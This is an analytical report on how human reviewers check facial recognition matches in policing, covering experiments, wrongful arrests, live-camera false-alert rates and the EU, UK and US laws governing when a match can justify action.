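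Students also chose fillers more often in the last row, though that rise could be chance. The fillers weren't chosen to look more like the man as the gallery grew, so the rise may have another cause. The largest gallery appeared only in the second half of the experiment, which used a new group of students and replaced two of the men, and that group may have been readier to choose somebody. To allow for this, we can compare only the students who chose anyone. About 20% of them picked the lookalike from each of the smaller galleries, and 32% picked the one from the largest, while choosing at random would give 17%. The effect is still there, but it is smaller and much less certain.

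The percentages are also based on few faces. The 20.2% represents 21 choices spread over the lookalikes of six men, and one or two very close resemblances could account for many of those choices. To fix this, the study would need more men rather than more students.

Argueta and colleagues conclude that larger galleries also make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weak. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average confidence of students who chose somebody was 5.8 with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest. Only the difference between the two larger galleries was statistically significant. The averages also include students who chose a filler, so they don't show how confident people were about the lookalike. Students were clearly more confident, at 7.5, when the right man was in the line-up.

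Real witnesses to a robbery may well do worse than the students, who had up to five minutes to sort several clear pictures and had to remember the face for only a minute. All the men were Black, and all the participants were students at one American university. In practice, an examiner would also usually choose the suspect from a list of candidates, a step the experiment left out. The researchers doubt that this step would help much, because the top candidates from a large gallery all tend to look like the probe.

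A line-up can still provide some evidence if witnesses pick the right man more than half the time and a lookalike a fifth of the time, but that evidence isn't independent of the software's match.

### Choosing and training reviewers

Selecting people for ability is the most promising improvement, because individuals differ so much. White and colleagues note that these differences are stable from one test to another, so a good score is more than luck. They argue that choosing staff by their results would produce large gains at little cost. Employers need a test that resembles the job. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018) describes a candidate-list test for passport staff with two versions, each built around 80 application photographs. An employer can select people with one version and use the other to check that they still perform well.

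*Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023) applied the idea to police, and officers with the talent did well on difficult lists in the laboratory. But Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends of the seven-point scale, while examiners used the whole scale and agreed with one another more often. An answer of "probably" can help a detective decide how much more evidence to look for, so a police unit may prefer an examiner to an equally accurate super-recogniser.

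The evidence on training is less clear. Examiners are better than ordinary staff, but White and colleagues couldn't say whether the cause was their training, natural ability, feedback or the company of other specialists. They cite studies in which people improved when they worked in groups or learned whether their answers were right, and others in which methods recommended to professionals didn't help. Argueta and colleagues noticed that students relied on hair, a habit worth training people out of. Students often hesitated over a picture of the right man because he had braids in one photograph and a buzz cut in another.

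Telling reviewers to take their time may help less than expected. Hua and colleagues found that people did worse when they saw the faces for only two seconds. But Heyer and colleagues found that faster answers were more often right, probably because people answer easy cases quickly. If a reviewer has spent ten minutes on a pair, it may be too hard for anyone to decide.

### Hiding the machine's answer

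Experiments have given conflicting results on whether reviewers should see the score. Mueller and colleagues gave Londoners 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which showed different people, along with advice from an algorithm that got every pair right. One group saw the algorithm's similarity score and another saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount. But those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about pairs that were difficult for the algorithm. Those who saw the score sensibly relied on the algorithm less when the score was near the threshold.

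Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, modelled their experiment on the Italian police's system, which always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage. They showed 180 people such lists with the percentages, without them, or with an instruction to ignore them. Overall, the percentages did not significantly affect accuracy.

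When people in the study saw one face at a time and the right person wasn't on the list, they correctly chose nobody in 76% of lists without percentages, 57% with percentages, and 48% with percentages they had been told to ignore. Each group had only 20 people, and the overall pattern wasn't statistically significant. Still, telling people to ignore the percentages may backfire, and it is easy to hide them instead.

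The two experiments tested different tasks. A score helps someone who is checking one pair, knows where the threshold is and has good reason to trust the software. It helps less when someone is reviewing 50 candidates, most or all of them wrong. For a police list, it is safer to hide the scores until the reviewer has judged every candidate. The same reasoning supports hiding the ranks and shuffling the faces. White and colleagues shuffled their lists but didn't test a ranked version for comparison, so the benefit is unproven.

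Screen layout also affects how well people check matches. In Naser and colleagues' experiment, people who saw several faces at once wrongly picked somebody in 28% of the lists that didn't contain the right person, compared with about 40% for people who saw the faces in smaller groups or one at a time. The layout is easy to change, but the participants were mostly young and untrained.

Reviewers who record a judgement before seeing the system's answer can still be swayed by it if they're allowed to change their judgement afterwards. In the study by Hua and colleagues, many participants gave up correct answers this way. A police unit could lock the first judgement and send the pictures to a second reviewer who doesn't know about it. Someone else would then compare both opinions with the system's score. Howard and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for forensic work, with a third party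 combining the results. The second reviewer, who could otherwise infer from receiving a case that somebody thought it was a match, should also receive some pictures that the first one rejected.

### Testing reviewers at work

A police unit can measure how good its reviewers are by slipping test cases into their normal work, as White and colleagues propose. Some tests search with a picture of someone known not to be in the gallery, so the reviewer should reject everybody on the list. Others use a new picture of someone who is in the gallery. The pictures should be as dark and blurred as the usual ones, and the reviewer mustn't recognise the person.

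Measuring one reviewer's error rate accurately takes many tests. If a reviewer accepts 15 of 50 planted false matches, the measured rate is 30%, but the true rate could easily be from 19% to 44%. With 200 planted matches and the same measured rate, the range narrows to 24% to 37%. At one test a day, 200 tests take most of a working year for each reviewer, although a unit can learn its average rate sooner by pooling its reviewers' results.

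Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed about a quarter of impostors when half of the pairs showed different people, and nearly half of the impostors when only a tenth did. White and colleagues' passport officers checked about 60 lists a day, and one estimate put fraud at one application in 400, so an officer would meet a real case about once every seven working days. One planted match a day would make matches nearly eight times as common. The officer might then catch more fraud, but the test results would overstate how well the officer does without planted matches.

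When police search without a threshold, true matches are rare among the candidates, so reviewers may become too ready to reject candidates rather than too ready to accept them. Passport experiments can't show which happens, and most of the other experiments used clear photographs and participants who weren't doing police work. Mueller and colleagues say that police and border staff, who know the consequences of a mistake, might be less biased than their volunteers, and that someone should test this.

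Police reviewers also work under conditions that these experiments left out. They may know that a candidate has been convicted of a similar crime, or that a detective is waiting for a name. Either could lead them to accept a weaker resemblance, much as a label does, but the size of that effect in a working police unit is unknown. Their missed matches are even harder to count, because when a reviewer rejects the right person, the record looks the same as if that person had never been in the database.

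## What has happened when people acted on a match?

In the best-documented wrongful arrests, police had evidence against the match before they arrested anyone, or could easily have got it. Officers working with live street cameras usually speak to the person before deciding whether to arrest them, and the false alerts that police have reported from recent deployments mostly ended with that conversation. Nobody knows how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest, because police learn of only some mistakes.

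### From a face search to a cell

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police compared a still from the shop's camera with their photographs, and their examiner picked a driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, which the software had ranked ninth of 243 candidates for similarity. The New York Times reported that the document sent to Detroit's detectives had a warning in capital letters that the result was not probable cause to arrest.

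A detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked it. The contractor had never seen the thief in person, only the shop's recording. The software had searched with a still from that recording, so the contractor's choice added very little. Nobody asked Williams where he had been that evening. (He later found a video he had posted while driving home from work.)

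Scientific American's *Police Facial Recognition Technology Can't Tell Black People Apart* recounts that officers handcuffed Williams in front of his family and neighbours. They held him for about 30 hours. Williams says that when he held the still next to his face, a detective said the computer must have got it wrong. The match was wrong, but an examiner, a detective and a witness had also got it wrong. Prosecutors dropped the case, and Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 to settle his lawsuit.

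James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, told a public meeting in 2020 that the technology used by itself would misidentify people about 96% of the time. The figure was a rough guess, but because he believed it, his force had strong reason to investigate before making an arrest.

Three years after Williams's arrest, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking. Argueta and colleagues report that a search with a still from surveillance video returned an old booking photograph of her, and that police used a different picture for the line-up, from an old driving licence, although a newer licence photograph existed. The victim picked the old licence photograph. An up-to-date picture would have given the victim a better chance of noticing that Woodruff was not the carjacker.

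Woodruff's advanced pregnancy was missing from the victim's description as well as from the footage. A court later dismissed the charges.

Argueta and colleagues list nine wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the wrong person after a face search. One of the nine, Trevis Williams, was arrested in New York in 2025. The New York Times reported that the victim had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter than Williams, and that Williams's phone placed him miles away. Another, Christopher Gatlin, was arrested in St Louis and spent more than 16 months in jail. According to The Washington Post, body camera footage showed a detective steering the victim towards Gatlin's photograph after the victim had chosen others. When a detective steers a witness in this way, the witness's choice repeats the software's suggestion.

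### A match passed from one force to another

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota. According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), another police agency ran the facial recognition search, and a Fargo detective used the result to get a nationwide warrant. The television station WDAY reported that the detective had also looked at Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures, and had written that she resembled the suspect in face, build and hair.

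That second check also tested only for resemblance. The evidence that mattered was Lipps's bank records, which showed her buying things in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away, around the time of the frauds. Her lawyer obtained them after she had been in jail for months. The Fargo police could have asked for them before seeking a warrant, and they were presumably used to reading bank records, since the crime was bank fraud.

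Prosecutors dropped the charges, and Lipps is suing for $10 million. The police deny that they broke the law. They can deny this even if they had the wrong woman, because the lawsuit is about whether they had good enough grounds to arrest her. The dropped charges and her months in jail are on record, but her claims about how carelessly the police acted are still allegations.

The same distinction applies in Jacksonville, Florida, where a warrant application included Robert Dillon's "93% match". Argueta and colleagues list Dillon among the people whose photographs a witness also picked. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames police for treating candidates as probable cause instead of as leads to investigate. The claim that a sergeant withheld the other candidates and their scores comes from Dillon's own lawsuit, but anyone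 can check on a map that his home is 300 miles from the restaurant.

In both cases, the people who ran the search and the people who investigated the crime knew little about each other's work. A Fargo detective who had seen a long list of similar-looking women might have trusted the name less. An examiner who knew that the suspect was supposedly a regular customer might have asked where Dillon lived.

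### What British inspectors found

In December 2025 the British government admitted that its face recognition software was biased, but relied on people to catch the errors. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* says the police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator. The inspectors' report, published on 11 November 2026, is a way to check whether the police were right to be confident.

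The procedures did not always work. Bot Mutiny quotes the report as saying that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". (RFR is retrospective facial recognition, which searches with existing pictures.) Others did too little to confirm a possible match before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate investigative action.

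The inspectors warned that this could lead to wrongful arrests, but they did not establish how many it had caused. Even a low failure rate would matter, because about 216,000 searches returned at least one possible match in the year to March 2026. If officers mishandled only one in 1,000 of those, there would be about 216 cases a year.

Missing records make the real number of wrongful arrests hard to find. According to CaraComp, the inspectors found that police don't always log their use of the software, so someone can become a suspect without any record of why. This weakens the police chiefs' earlier assurance that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, because a force that didn't log a search can't easily connect it with an arrest that later turns out to be wrong.

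Police forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The people in those photographs remain in the gallery and can still come up as possible matches for crimes in towns they have never visited.

Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called the treatment of results as evidence alarming. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". The report contained support for both reactions. The inspectors accept that these searches help to solve crimes, and *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition*, a UK Parliament document, credits the searches with 127 arrests after the disorder of summer 2024. The total does not show how many of those arrested were the right people.

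### Street cameras with few false alerts

The results from live cameras look much better. Western Australia's police tried them at 43 locations between 22 June and 31 October 2026. They scanned 1,380,882 faces and made 122 arrests, according to the Western Australian Government's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Nine of the system's 292 alerts were wrong.

The government gives the error rate as 0.00065%, which is nine errors divided by the number of faces scanned. Civil Liberties Australia disputes this method. Errors made up 3.1% of alerts, which is the figure an officer needs, and the system did well by either measure.

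British police have reported similar results:

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 96.9% |
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | About 3.1 million | 2,077 | 10 | 99.5% |
| Essex Police, 38 deployments | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 98.4% |

The Metropolitan Police alert figures are from POST, which says the force used a threshold of 0.6. The number of faces is from the force's annual report. The Essex figures are from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*. Because Essex had only 61 alerts, the true share of wrong ones could be as high as 9%.

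Short watchlists probably helped. Essex Police's lists covered 1,322 identities across all 38 deployments, compared with 18,000 images in the earlier example, where half the alerts were wrong.

The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on who is in the crowd. At the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair, the Western Australian cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, or one per 15,000 faces, compared with one per 4,700 over the whole trial. The published figures don't include how many of the 15 were wrong. If false alerts were as common per face at the show as elsewhere, there would have been one or two, or about 10% of the alerts. An alert at the show would then have been about three times as likely to be wrong, because a smaller share of the crowd was on the watchlist.

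The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests in the year shown in the table, fewer than half the number of correct alerts (2,067). A correct alert need not lead to an arrest. Some people are on a watchlist because a court has set conditions they must follow, and officers only need to check that they are doing so. In Western Australia, half of the alerts led to conversations with registered sex offenders. Accuracy figures can't show whether those conversations were worthwhile policing.

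Eight of the force's ten false alerts involved Black people, according to its annual report. Even if 40% of the people who passed the cameras were Black, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance only about once in 80 times. That calculation treats the alerts as independent, but the same lookalike could have set off several. Even so, the imbalance fits the differences that laboratory tests found at lower thresholds.

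### Which check stopped the mistakes?

Officers in Western Australia spoke to all nine people who were wrongly flagged and arrested none of them, according to the police commissioner, Col Blanch, quoted in CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026). Manx Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial* reports that a later Metropolitan Police pilot produced one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by, and that officers spoke to that person and let them go.

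The conversation stopped these mistakes from becoming arrests, which the police present as human review working. But a person was also supposed to review each Western Australian alert before officers acted on it, and the nine got through that review. If reviewers dismissed other false alerts on the screen, the published count seems to leave them out, which would make the software look better and the reviewers look worse.

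Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six Metropolitan Police trials in 2018 and 2019. The system produced 42 matches. Officers judged 16 of them not credible and tried to stop the people in the other 26, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the system had misidentified 14.

If all 16 dismissed matches were wrong, the most favourable assumption for the reviewers, they caught 16 of at least 30 false matches and let 14 (47%) through. This is worse than the 30% used in the earlier examples, and it comes from officers working in real operations. The sample is small and the software is old, but few other field studies have counted what reviewers did with false matches.

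A conversation works so well because the officer doesn't have to rely on the person's face. But the person has done nothing wrong and may be frightened or late for work. Blanch remarked that nobody complained, but that doesn't prove nobody minded.

None of these deployments shows how many listed people walked past without setting off an alert. The force also said that crime in the pilot area fell by 10.5%, according to a Sky News report carried by Manx Radio. Without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the cameras.

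### Why known wrongful arrests don't give an error rate

The error rate for arrests after face searches in the United States is unknown, because neither the number of wrongful arrests nor the total number of arrests is known. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests by March 2026, and the ACLU has documented more than a dozen. Both counts include only cases that became public.

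A case usually becomes public because the arrested person had a strong alibi, found a lawyer and learned that police had used face recognition. People who never learn about the search can't attribute their arrest to it. Others may plead guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail, and then they don't count as wrongly arrested.

The number of arrests that follow a face match is also hard to find because no national record exists. Twelve known wrongful arrests would be a rate of 1.2% if police had made 1,000 arrests after a match, but 0.012% if they had made 100,000. If only one wrongful arrest in ten becomes known, both rates are ten times as high. The known cases are compatible with all of these rates, so they can't show whether wrongful arrests are common or rare.

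The races of the people arrested are hard to interpret for the same reason. Most of the known victims are Black, which could be because the software makes more false matches for Black people, because police run more searches for Black suspects, or both.

The Washington Post examined eight wrongful arrests and found that police had skipped at least one basic investigative step in every one. This is good evidence about those eight cases, because an alibi check would have prevented several of them, but it is weaker evidence about what causes wrongful arrests in general. Detectives might skip the same steps in most correct arrests, which nobody investigates. Cases in which detectives did check the alibi are also unlikely to appear among wrongful arrests, because the check would have cleared the suspect.

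Figures from live cameras would be a poor way to fill the gap. An officer can usually establish who a person is within minutes of a live alert, so police find out about most false alerts they act on. They may never find out about a false match from a search with an old still, when the suspect isn't there to answer questions. The pictures in these searches are also often worse, and the galleries far larger.

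Police could measure the rate themselves. They would have to log every search, record which ones led to an arrest, and follow a random sample of those cases to the end, including the ones nobody complained about. The sample would need to be large, because 300 cases without an error would still be consistent with a rate of 1%.

### A fingerprint that fooled four examiners

Human review can fail even when the reviewers are highly trained. In March 2004, bombs on trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, which searched a database covering tens of millions of people. The software returned 20 candidates, and the fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

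An FBI examiner decided that the print was Mayfield's. A second examiner verified the result, and a unit chief agreed. In April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its identification. Agents arrested Mayfield in May, although they had no record that he had recently travelled abroad. A fourth examiner, whom the court had appointed at the defence's request, also concluded that the print was Mayfield's.

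On the same day, the Spanish police announced that the fingerprint belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody. The FBI withdrew its identification and apologised, and the government later paid him $2 million.

The US Justice Department's inspector general investigated and reported in 2006 that the two men's prints were unusually similar, and that a search of such a large database was likely to turn up a close lookalike if one existed. The examiners had also reasoned in a circle, because after seeing Mayfield's print they began to find details in the blurred Madrid print that they hadn't marked before, and explained away the differences. The second examiner knew what the first had decided.

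In this case, an official inquiry with access to the examiners and their notes established how the mistake happened. Most of the face recognition cases have had no such inquiry, which is one reason their details are still disputed.

The inspector general concluded that Mayfield's religion played no part in the first identification, since the examiners didn't know he was a Muslim. But it probably made the FBI slower to reconsider after the Spanish police objected. His religion was very weak evidence for the match, because a great many people share a suspect's religion and have nothing to do with the crime. Background information of this kind still feels like independent support for a match.

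The four examiners' opinions were far from independent, because they all compared the same two similar prints and at least some of them knew the earlier verdict. The Spanish police corrected the mistake by finding a better match, not by asking a fifth person to examine Mayfield's print.

### One wrong digit

Almost anyone can read a number plate, whereas comparing faces or fingerprints is difficult. In March 2009 a camera on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 as a 7 on the plate of Denise Green's Lexus, which produced the number of a stolen truck. The federal appeals court opinion in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) describes what followed.

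It was dark, and the officer in the camera car couldn't read the plate in the blurred picture. He radioed a description of the Lexus and asked a dispatcher to check the number the camera had reported. The dispatcher confirmed that the number was on the stolen list and belonged to a GMC truck. A sergeant then saw the Lexus and stopped it without reading the whole plate. Several officers pointed guns at Green, who was 47, made her kneel and handcuffed her. The stop lasted up to 20 minutes, until they checked her actual plate number and found that the car wasn't stolen.

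The dispatcher's check could confirm only that the misread number was on the list, not that it was on the car. Each officer seems to have assumed that the other had read the plate. The best evidence of a mistake was in the radio reply, which was for a truck, while the car was a Lexus.

Raising the threshold would be a poor remedy for this, because an officer behind the car can check the plate in a few seconds. Officers should make that check every time. Suppose cameras read 100,000 plates a day and misread 1% of them, and one misread number in 1,000 happens to be on the stolen list. That would produce one false alert a day, and without the check, 365 drivers a year might be made to kneel.

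### When the reviewer is right and it makes no difference

Staff can approach the wrong person even when the software has made a correct match. In SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), Warren Rajah describes being told to leave a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London after staff looked back and forth between a phone and his face. Sainsbury's and Facewatch, the company that supplies the system, said the alert was for somebody else and staff had approached the wrong man. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph to show that he wasn't on the watchlist. If the companies are right, the match may have been correct, and a higher threshold would not have prevented the mistake.

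In April 2025, staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. The shop's recording showed that he had paid for a packet of cat treats. Facewatch again blamed human error. The system may well have recognised Long correctly, but he should never have been on the watchlist. Accuracy tests don't count this kind of mistake, because they treat the watchlist as correct.

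In October 2025, armed police responded to a gun-detection system's mistake even though a reviewer had caught it. A 16-year-old was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice, eating a packet of crisps. Omnilert's software, which checks the school's camera images for guns, flagged the crumpled packet as a possible weapon. The software doesn't identify people, but it also needs a confidence threshold.

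According to the principal's letter to families, the school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming there was no weapon. The principal, who hadn't realised it had been cancelled, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, made the boy kneel, and handcuffed and searched him. They found no gun, and later showed him the picture that had set off the alert.

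The district's superintendent said the program had done what it was supposed to do by raising an alert for people to check. Omnilert also said the process had worked as intended. They were right in the narrow sense that the program raised an alert and somebody checked it correctly. People could die if the program missed a real gun, so a school has good reason to choose a low threshold and accept some false alarms, as long as somebody checks them.

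Before anyone had finished checking the alert, the school had sent it to the principal, who could call the police, and the cancellation didn't reach the principal in time. A better reviewer or a different threshold wouldn't have fixed this. The district could have held the alert back from the principal until security staff had confirmed it, which would have delayed the response to a real gun by a few seconds. Or it could have told everyone who had received the alert that it was cancelled, and made sure they saw the message before they called anyone.

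## What do laws and official rules require?

Most laws and official rules let police use a match as a lead but forbid them from acting on the match alone. Few set a minimum score or a maximum error rate, and many don't specify how much a person must do before a decision counts as human.

### Four kinds of requirement

Lawmakers and police chiefs have tried four kinds of rule, each of which prevents a different mistake:

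| Requirement | What it prevents | What it lets through | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum score or a maximum error rate | A lax threshold that floods officers with wrong candidates | A close lookalike, who scores high | The College of Policing's limit of 1 false alert per 1,000 people |
| Confirmation by a person | Action on a match that a careful look would rule out | A lookalike who also fools the reviewer | The European Union's two-person check |
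| Independent evidence before action | The arrest of a lookalike who has no connection with the crime | Weak evidence that fits many people | Indiana's law on line-ups |
| A ban on decisions based solely on a match | An arrest with nothing else behind it | A decision in which a reviewer or witness only repeats the match | Articles 5 and 26 of the EU AI Act |

In Robert Williams's case, an examiner and a detective both accepted the match, and a witness then picked his photograph. Detroit police could have claimed to satisfy a rule requiring human confirmation and a ban on relying solely on the match. They had no independent evidence, so a rule requiring such evidence would have stopped the arrest.

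Few of these laws set a number, partly because each company scores confidence on its own scale. A limit on errors avoids that problem, but lawmakers would still have to specify which pictures and what gallery size it applies to. The EU AI Act sets no number. Its Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and makes developers state their accuracy figures in the instructions.

A law that Washington State passed in 2020 requires public agencies to test face recognition in the conditions where they will use it before they rely on it for decisions with legal effects. Trained people with authority to change the result must review those decisions, and police may not treat a match as their sole basis for probable cause.

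### What the EU AI Act requires

The strictest human check in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is in Article 14(5). Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule covers *remote biometric identification*, which is identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by searching a database. If a supermarket searched shoppers' faces against a watchlist, two people would need to confirm an alert before staff told anyone to leave, assuming data protection law allowed the search at all. The rule doesn't cover a phone or passport gate that only checks whether someone is who they claim to be.

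The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who knows what the first decided is a much weaker check. The Act's introductory text allows the system's operator to be one of the two people, and suggests that recording both checks in the system's log could be enough. But a log showing that two people clicked "confirm" doesn't prove that either looked carefully.

National or EU law can lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The rule still covers police in a country that passes no such law. The case for an exception is strongest at a live camera, because the person may have disappeared before a second reviewer has looked. It is much weaker when a detective is checking an old still and can easily wait for a colleague. If a country uses the exception in both situations, its police can act after one person's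 check, while a shop will still need two people to turn away a customer.

Article 5 forbids police from using recognition systems to identify people in real time in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. In these cases, police need permission from a court or an independent authority, normally in advance. Even with permission, they may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

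Article 26(10) applies the same limit to searches with recorded images and bans untargeted searches that have no link to a crime. Police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must request permission beforehand or within 48 hours. But they don't need permission to initially identify a potential suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. That probably exempts the most common search, in which a detective wants to identify someone recorded by a shop's camera.

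Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems like these. Until then, the Act's ban on relying solely on a match protects someone whom a live camera flags, but not someone whom police find by searching with an old picture. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the systems they already used comply.

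### When does a decision count as human?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and where a law authorises the decision, with tighter conditions for biometric data. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for police. If national law permits such a decision, the directive requires at least a right to human intervention.

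Whether the rule applies then depends on the word "solely". In guidelines they endorsed in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. They rejected the reading that "solely" means no person took part at all, which would exempt a decision even if the officer reviewing it approves every alert.

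The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender had refused her one. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court's reasoning could also apply to a company that sends watchlist alerts to shops whose guards nearly always act on them, although the court was considering credit and might treat face recognition differently.

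Britain loosened its general rule on solely automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept stricter conditions for sensitive data, including biometrics used to identify people. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". A court could look at how long reviewers spend on each match and how often they reject one. If they approve 400 matches in a row at five seconds each, their involvement is hard to call meaningful, even if most of the matches are right.

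Governments have used similarly flexible wording for weapons. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, so the protection depends on what commanders consider appropriate. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules after 13 years of talks, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, but governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding.

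### A Kentucky judge rules on a match alone

In the United States, the Constitution forbids arrest without probable cause, so courts can limit the use of face matches without a new law. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes Meredith's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

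Meredith also denied *qualified immunity* at this stage to the detective, Ryan Kilmer of the Florence Police Department. This defence protects officials from paying damages unless they broke a clearly established rule, so without it an officer can be personally liable. However, a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Kilmer can still dispute that he had nothing except the match. The ruling also doesn't bind judges in other courts.

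According to Osorio's complaint, the police department already had a policy that treated matches only as leads. A template policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) similarly warns that face recognition doesn't by itself establish probable cause. If the allegations are right, Kilmer ignored his own department's rule. A lawsuit can penalize breaking such a rule, but only after someone has been jailed and has found a lawyer.

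CaraComp reports that photographs of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, show clear differences in face shape and features from the suspect in the footage. A second look at the pictures might have been enough to tell the two people apart.

The ruling doesn't establish how much corroboration police need, and they couldn't determine that from a better-calibrated score. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the US Supreme Court called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". A detective therefore can't meet the constitutional standard just by showing that a match passed a numerical threshold.

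In the Cleveland murder case, a camera recorded the killing, but the picture was too unclear for police to identify anyone themselves. The ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025) compares a face match to a tip from an anonymous informant, another kind of uncertain lead that courts have experience with. Such a tip can't justify an arrest on its own.

Comparing a face match to an anonymous tip undervalues good software, because a laboratory can measure the software's error rate but nobody can measure an anonymous caller's. The comparison is still useful for deciding what to do next. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received an anonymous letter predicting how a couple would travel to collect drugs, and then saw much of the prediction come true. The Supreme Court held that the letter and the police's observations together gave probable cause. For a face match, the equivalent of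 those observations is evidence such as phone records or a stolen item, not another person's opinion of the face.

### Requiring evidence before a line-up

Indiana's 2026 law restricts lineups, the step that often turns a face match into an arrest. Argueta and colleagues quote its rule that police who identify a suspect by face recognition "may not conduct a lineup unless there is other evidence" to support a belief that the suspect committed the crime. Psychologists had already recommended that police have evidence against someone before showing that person's picture to a witness.

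Suppose a candidate from a face search has a 10% chance of being the culprit. In the experiment by Argueta and colleagues, students chose the right man in 54.9% of line-ups and the lookalike from the largest gallery in 20.2%. At those rates, being chosen from a line-up would multiply the odds that the candidate is the culprit by about 2.7. That would raise the chance to about 23%, so more than three out of four such identifications would be wrong.

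Suppose that police first look for records placing the candidate near the crime, and find them for half of the guilty candidates and 5% of the innocent ones. Such records raise the chance that a candidate is guilty from 10% to 53%. If a witness then picks the candidate from a line-up, the chance rises to 75%, which still seems low for an arrest. Requiring such records before a line-up spares 95% of the innocent candidates from one, but it also excludes half of the guilty ones unless police find other evidence.

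These figures are invented, except for the students' choices. Weak evidence would help much less. For example, if "other evidence" could include living in the same city, most wrong candidates from a local gallery would meet the requirement. Argueta and colleagues think a law like Indiana's might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. That is plausible, as long as police and judges take the requirement seriously.

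Detroit accepted a stricter version in June 2024, when it settled Williams's lawsuit. Its police may not arrest someone solely because of a face match, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. Before holding a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The settlement also requires training on the technology's errors and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years, which makes it more binding than a policy the police could rewrite.

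Without the line-up rule, police might treat a witness's choice as corroboration of a face search match. In a brief supporting Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit, the ACLU (2024) argued that an identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. On that view, the problem remains even if the officer runs the line-up perfectly.

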